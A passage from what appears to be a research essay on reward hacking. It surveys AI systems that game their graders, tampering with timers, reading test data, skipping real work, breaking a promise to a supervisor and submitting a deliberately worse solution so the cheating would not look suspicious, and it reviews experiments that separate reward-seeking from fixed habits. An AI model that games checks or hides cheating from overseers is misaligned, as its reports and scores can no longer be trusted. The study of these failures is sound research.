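Each of the other three explanations rises to about 32.7%. A thousand more episodes of the same exploit would bring each close to a third but no higher, because all three predict the same behavior. The exploit is strong evidence that the behavior did not track the actual outcome, but it gives no reason to prefer reward-seeking to a routine as the explanation.

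Even the evidence that the behavior didn't track the actual outcome depends on what the policy was able to do. If the hand never learned to grasp, its failure to grasp a ball is weak evidence that the behavior wasn't tracking a grasp. The 5% in the example is appropriate only if the task could actually be completed and the policy was able to complete it. Turner's definition includes this requirement, since it concerns what the agent does when it can get either the reward or the completed task.

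The reading and the reward number are particularly easy to confuse because the number is normally calculated from the reading. Readers of Turner's later essay discuss a program that was told to make some code run faster and instead altered the timer to return zero. One argues that a timer is an input to the reward function, much like a camera, so the program had falsified the reading and left the reward calculation alone. Another describes a weak kind of reward optimization, in which an agent does whatever would make an untampered reward function give a higher score. Such an agent might cover a lens but would not overwrite the stored score. This reader doubts the distinction matters in practice, because a deployed system usually has no reward signal to overwrite. It would matter more if systems kept learning during use, or if their designers were deciding whether to protect the sensor or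 the memory.

Each of the four cases below separated the actual outcome from the measured one but did not separate other quantities that the behavior might have tracked. The last column lists changes on the assumption that the experimenter has switched learning off.

| Case | What separated | What stayed together | Further change that would divide the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping hand | A real grasp and the appearance of one | The appearance, the predicted approval that served as reward, and a position between ball and camera | Move the ball and the camera independently, and let the policy observe both |
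| Sims's swimmers | Speed under correct physics and speed in the faulty simulator | Simulated speed, the fitness score and the twitch | Repair the simulator, then hold back one joint and see which motion, if any, the creature restores |
| Wall-sliding navigator | Progress on the real robot and progress in Habitat | Simulated progress, the path-length score and a habit of driving straight at the goal | Arrange walls so that sliding sometimes leads to a dead end, then shift the reported position |
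| REALab's reward learner | Apples collected and the distance between the blocks | The reading, the reward number and a routine for carrying blocks | Reverse the encoding, then make the displayed reading differ from the stored reward |

Some of these changes need preparation. In REALab, the agent could respond to a difference between the reading and the stored reward only if it could see both. The experimenter would have to show the agent both numbers throughout training, when they always matched, and make them differ only in the test. If the agent then moved the blocks to raise the reading even as the stored reward fell, it would be tracking the reading.

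The navigator's policy received its reported position as an input, so it may have tracked the report rather than the robot's actual position. An experimenter could test this separately by adding a meter to the reported position. If the robot then stopped a meter short of the goal, it was following the report, just as the thermostat followed the temperature at its sensor.

Knowing a policy's inputs can rule out some candidate quantities without an experiment. Of the four agents, probably only REALab's observed the numbers that training used as its reward, so it is the only one that might plausibly have tracked them. An agent could also act on a belief about what will earn reward without observing the reward, and researchers have tested this in language models by changing such beliefs. Nothing suggests that a creature that sensed only joint angles, contact and light had such beliefs.

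Reward-seeking covers several possibilities. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes agents that care about the reward for an episode, agents that care about the total reward that reinforces a single action, and agents that care about being selected for use, even if that means getting less reward. It treats fixed unintended habits, such as writing the expected answer into a program to pass a faulty test, separately. No experiment on the hand, the swimmers, the navigator or the REALab agent makes distinctions nearly this fine.

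### Policies that might track the outcome most of the time

Someone could object that an exploit shows only what a policy does where it learned the exploit, and that elsewhere it may track the actual outcome. The toy policy above gives this some support, since its weight on the actual outcome was still 0.50 after the rewarded exploit. Turner also expects that policies will often consist of many habits, each active in a particular kind of situation. If so, no single quantity need explain everything a policy does.

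In REALab, for example, the agent that learned from value advice mostly gathered apples and picked up blocks only when it came right up to them. Its behavior around the blocks is not a good reason to deny that it might have been pursuing apples in the rest of the room.

The objection is right that an exploit supports only a limited conclusion. An exploit makes it unlikely that the policy tracks the actual outcome in every situation where the outcome and the reading differ. In the Bayesian example, it would not count against the hypothesis that the policy tracked the outcome except in the exploited situation, because that hypothesis would predict the exploit as well as the other three do.

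The agent's good behavior away from the blocks does not support the objection either. Collecting an apple there also raised the agent's feedback, so an agent that tracked the feedback would have gathered apples just as diligently. To show that the agent was pursuing apples, an experimenter would have to separate apples from feedback in a new way, far from any block and with learning switched off. For instance, the displayed feedback could stop responding to apples in one corner of the room and respond instead to something the agent already knew how to do, such as standing on a sensor. An agent that followed the feedback should leave for the sensor once it had seen the change. If the agent kept gathering apples, the experimenter could conclude that it was not following the feedback in that corner, provided it had learned to use the display. Moving the apples behind an unfamiliar obstacle would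 then help show whether the agent was pursuing them or repeating a route.

Anyone who makes the objection also has to say beforehand where the exception ends, because otherwise the objection fits any result. For example, the claim that the agent tracks apples except within reach of a block predicts that it will leave distant blocks alone, even if the experimenter makes moving them more rewarding and lets the agent see this. Kumar and colleagues built REALab so that feedback can also depend on the position of a single block or on a block's orientation. An experimenter could use these options to check whether the exception covers only the pairs of blocks the agent knew from training or any object that carries its feedback.

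## Language-model agents that falsify measurements, and tests of what they follow

The agents in REALab had to carry blocks around a room to change their feedback. An agent built on a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, may only have to edit a file. Such agents write programs, run them and read the results, often on the same computer as the software that scores them.

In programming tasks, the scoring software serves as the sensor. A unit test runs the agent's program on a known input and compares the output with the expected answer. A timer reads the computer's clock before and after the program runs and reports the difference. The designer wants a program that is correct on every input, or one that does the same work faster, but the score depends only on the tests passed and the clock readings.

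### Speedups that were not real

In June 2025 METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reported that recent models had cheated on its programming and research tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, lists the methods as exploiting visible tests, using stored answers and manipulating the timer. Manipulating the timer can shorten a program's measured running time without making the program faster.

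*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results* describes an attempt to repeat the finding with OpenAI's o3 model. The task was to speed up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) a language model. A second language model classed all ten runs as cheating based on their transcripts, although the experimenter had checked this judge on only a few examples. In one message, o3 wrote, "Real training is unnecessary for scoring." A script that skips the training does finish sooner, so even an accurate timer would show an improvement, but that time no longer measures how fast the script trains a model.

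In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. As Import AI (2025) reported, Sakana claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions, but some of these speedups proved to be false. Sakana had not realized this when it published them, and it apologized in a statement that appears in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. Its system had found a flaw in how the evaluation program used memory, which in a number of cases let kernels avoid the check for correct answers.

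Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes an exploit of this type in which the kernel does nothing. The evaluation program reads the kernel's output from memory it has used before, which presumably still holds the correct answer, so it marks the kernel as correct. Doing nothing takes almost no time, so the kernel also appears very fast.

Sakana's system combined a language model with evolutionary search. Once one kernel happened to exploit the flaw, the search could keep and copy it because it scored well, much as Sims's program had kept the creatures that twitched. The false speedups therefore don't show that the language model had set out to falsify the measurements.

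Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's own report on the model's abilities and risks, includes a note on reward hacking. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the findings, one task was to speed up the training of a language model. Mythos Preview found a function that ran outside the timed part of the program and moved the computation there, so the timer measured only a simple lookup.

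Suppose a timer measures all 100 seconds of a job. If the agent does 99 seconds of the work before the timer starts, the timer shows 1 second and the reported speedup is 100-fold, but the job still takes 100 seconds.

In another task, Mythos Preview had to build a program that forecasts future values from past ones. It found the grader's test data and trained the program on it. The grader then measured how well the program reproduced values from its training data.

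Better measurement, such as timing the whole job or clearing the memory first, would have fixed each of these faults, so they belong with sensor spoofing. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes a more general check that scores the agents' code on realistic tasks withheld from them and compares the result with the score they were trying to improve.

### How often models cheat

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests of hacking skill, where a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or did something the rules prohibited. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models cheated, at rates ranging from 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (OpenAI's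 GPT-5.4). AISI used a language model to search the transcripts and treats the figures as lower bounds, because the search may have missed some cases.

Rates like these depend heavily on the tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against pooling them and recommends reporting how much of the scoring code a model could inspect and whether the behavior continues after the loophole is closed.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) investigate what makes exploits more common. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. In one, the model must complete several tasks described in text files, but one file is empty. A program checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read this program, then invented a summary of a nonexistent article. In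 another setting, the model can reach its sales quota only by recording sales that don't count.

The leading 2025 models tested all exploited the scoring at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least often.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models before and after reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to improve the written reasoning a model produces before answering. The exploit rate rose in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) made a similar comparison with different tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* reports its rates as 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning.

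Greater ability may explain part of the increase, because some models without reasoning training got stuck in the task with the empty file before they had a chance to exploit it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether training had rewarded similar exploits or taught a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

Some exploits may come from a misunderstanding, and several models may have invented answers to the empty file because they took the instructions to require one. When the researchers told the models to skip any task they could not do, the rate of invented answers to that file fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%.

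One of the eight settings comes close to testing what the model follows. A customer service agent must end each conversation with a link for rating the agent, and the researchers compare how often it leaves out the link for friendly and for abusive customers. Leaving it out for abusive customers protects the agent's rating, but a model might also do this because a request for feedback seems out of place in a hostile conversation. The customer's mood and the likely rating change together, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

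### What written reasoning adds

A model's written reasoning can show more than its actions alone. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites another episode from the Mythos Preview card. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." A fixed routine for copying answers would be unlikely to lower the score on purpose. The remark is good evidence that the model was considering what someone checking its work would think.

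The absence of such remarks is weaker evidence. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They Cheat* (2026) reports that AISI found models often cheated without reasoning about it in writing and did not reliably admit it when asked. Højmark and colleagues cite a study of Claude Opus 4.8 in which Anthropic monitored the model's internal activity during training and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading.

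Written reasoning about a grader also may not have caused the action that follows it. Models sometimes write at length about several possible graders and then do something that doesn't clearly follow from any of that reasoning. In one group of tests, two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so at least some of those actions came without any such reasoning.

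Altering the network gives more direct evidence. Anthropic found that steering Claude Fable 5 away from its internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward in training. The representation therefore helped produce rewarded behavior, whether or not the model wrote about the grader.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, changed a model's beliefs about its grader to test whether its behavior would change to match. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a program that scores the model in training or testing, or one that monitors it in use. The definition excludes policies that earn high reward without representing it, a possibility Turner emphasized.

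The researchers first tried stating the grader's preferences in the prompt, but models sometimes recognized the statement as a test. With one prompt arrangement, GPT-5.5 favored the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. After they added a line that tends to make models think about being tested, the model favored the other side by 9 and 5 points.

They therefore put the belief into the model by training it on invented documents. They start with a description of a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code that uses double quotation marks. A language model expands the description into about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. The model under study is then trained to predict their text, as it was with ordinary text in its original training. The documents describe only what the grader rewards and never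 show AI systems using double quotation marks, because the model could simply imitate such examples.

Teaching a model only one belief would leave the result ambiguous. A model that learns that graders reward double quotation marks might infer that users like them too, and use them to please users. In an early experiment, a model that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. After training on documents about a fictional European law, it concluded that the leadership wanted it to follow that law.

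Each model therefore learns two conflicting preferences. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, and in the other copy's documents the preferences are reversed. Both copies then do the same programming tasks. Let $p_1$ be the share of programs in which the first copy uses double quotation marks, and $p_2$ the share in which the second copy does. Højmark and colleagues measure the gap between the copies as

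$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

This scale compensates for the limited room a feature has to become more common when 95% of programs already contain it. The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows the leadership, and near zero for a fixed routine, because the routine does the same thing in both copies.

Most of the experiments used three matters of coding style that have no correct answer: the type of quotation mark, how to build a list and how to handle errors. The experiments set the grader against the leadership, against users and, as a control, against the fictional European law.

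### Trying the method on known cases

To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, each to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three. In the comparison between the grader and the user, the model trained to please the grader showed a gap of 81 percentage points in the grader's favor.

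On three other sets of tasks, the method still identified the models trained to please the grader and the leadership, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this lean to weak training. When asked directly whom they served, the user-trained model named users 82% of the time, while the other two named the authorities they were trained to please 99% and 94% of the time. The original gpt-oss-120b had also leaned toward the grader, and training it to please users moved it toward users on every set of tasks.

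The explanation is plausible, but they gave it after seeing the result. The method seems more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for assessing a single model.

### Keeping or breaking a promise

The researchers then tested checkpoints of o3, copies that OpenAI had saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that trained the model's abilities but not its safety. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the late checkpoint followed the grader's style preferences more than the early one did, whichever authority opposed the grader. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap between them changed much less, so the late checkpoint had not simply become more responsive to every belief in the documents. The increase was uneven, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

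A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while the leadership insists on honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished. Each copy then has to complete a program with a restricted editing tool. It can get access to the tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it, so it must break the promise to finish the task.

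| o3 checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Each rate comes from about 300 runs. The odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high in one copy as in the other at the early checkpoint, and about 68 times as high at the late checkpoint. The late checkpoint did what the grader rewarded, according to its documents. A fixed habit of breaking promises would have produced similar rates in both copies, and a model that did what the leadership wanted would have shown the opposite pattern.

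Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as the copy that reached 87%. The documents therefore produced the gap mainly by making the other copy more honest. That copy's honesty depended on its belief that the grader would reward honesty, which is a poor reason to trust the model when no grader is present.

In a task where the model could avoid a bad outcome by falsifying reports to a regulator, beliefs about the grader again made a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

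### From cheating on tests to following the grader

A reward-hacking model may have only a narrow habit, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, rather than a general tendency to do what graders reward.

Højmark and colleagues looked for that tendency in two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research had trained with a reward for passing unit tests. Both had learned to edit the files that contained the tests. If they had learned only this habit, there would be no reason for documents about list-building style to affect the trained models more than the originals.

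The documents affected the models trained to cheat more than the originals. On short Python problems, they shifted the original gpt-oss-120b toward the grader's preferred way of building lists by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version trained to cheat by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 2 and 15 points. None of the documents mentioned the models' exploits, so training on faulty tests had apparently taught gpt-oss-120b a broader tendency to do what it believes graders reward. The evidence is weaker for Kimi K2.5, which fits Redwood's impression that the training had affected this model less.

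A model can have a fixed cheating routine as well as this broader tendency, so the result doesn't show that reward-seeking caused every edit to a test file. It also doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its network. The documents describe a grader whose judgment determines the score, so the result doesn't separate the measured outcome from the reward number either.

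### What else could produce the gap

The most serious alternative explanation is that the models remembered the grader's preferences but not the other parties'. When o3's checkpoints mentioned the documents in their reasoning, they almost always mentioned the grader's preferences and hardly ever anyone else's, and the late checkpoint generally did so more often than the early one. A model that remembers that the grader likes double quotation marks, but not that the leadership dislikes them, isn't choosing between the two. It might take the grader's preference as a sign of what everyone wants, an ambiguity the second belief was supposed to remove.

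Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only runs in which the model correctly recalled at least one of the two preferences and confused neither, and the gap still grew. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs on each of ten sets of tasks, and it did not require the model to recall both preferences. They also suggest setting the grader against Python's official style guide, to rule out the possibility that programming simply brings graders to mind, but they have not yet run that experiment.

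The promise experiment is less vulnerable to this objection, because a model hardly needs documents to predict that a supervisor would object to a broken promise. In one transcript, which the researchers selected as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership demanded honesty, but it also reasoned that it would lose the grader's approval if it failed the unit tests, and it broke the promise.

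Training on the documents can also change a model in unintended ways. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made broken promises less common, probably because both discuss honesty at length. After the document training, the version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to edit test files did so in only 2% of runs, no more often than the original model. It still passed an impossible test more often than the original model, in 39% of runs against 16%, by writing a special case into its own program. The document training may therefore have weakened one form of cheating in the model it was meant to help measure.

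The o3 results come from a single training run and predate the safety training OpenAI gave the model before release. They are evidence of what training for ability alone can produce, and the released o3 may behave differently.

A model that recognized the implanted beliefs as false could also hide what it would otherwise do. The researchers searched about 80,000 transcripts and found only one in which a model considered that the information about the grader might be a "red herring." The search could detect only doubts that a model put into words. The researchers expect the problem to grow as models become more capable.

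### A similar test for a robot

Højmark and colleagues do not count cases like the simulated grasping hand as reward-seeking, because those cases involve no awareness of a grader. Documents could not change the beliefs of a policy that receives only joint angles or camera images. Luo and colleagues re-rendered pictures, but only the reward model received them. A comparable test would have to give information about scoring to the policy itself, with learning switched off.

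An experimenter could give the policy that information through a lamp in its field of view. Suppose a robot first learns to sort blocks, and when the lamp is red, only moving red blocks earns reward, regardless of its instructions. It also learns to open the upper or middle drawer of a cabinet on instruction, always with the lamp off. One drawer has a red handle and the other a blue one.

In the test, the experimenter would turn learning off, keep the instruction the same and change the lamp from red to blue. A policy that had learned to use the lamp to infer how it would be scored should switch drawers. A policy that followed the instruction or repeated a routine should open the same drawer. Changing the instruction with the lamp off would show which of those two it was doing.

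If the lamp had been on during the drawer training and reward had depended on its color, switching drawers would show only that the policy had learned a second instruction. Even if the lamp was off then, the policy might have learned only to prefer objects that match the lamp. The experimenter could make this less likely by signaling the scoring rule in several unrelated ways during the block training, then testing combinations of signal and task that were absent from training.

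The method would also need controls like those for the language models. A second lamp, equally visible but unrelated to reward, would serve the same purpose as the European law. The experimenter could also check the test on policies deliberately trained to follow either the lamp or the instruction, since the right answer for those is already known.
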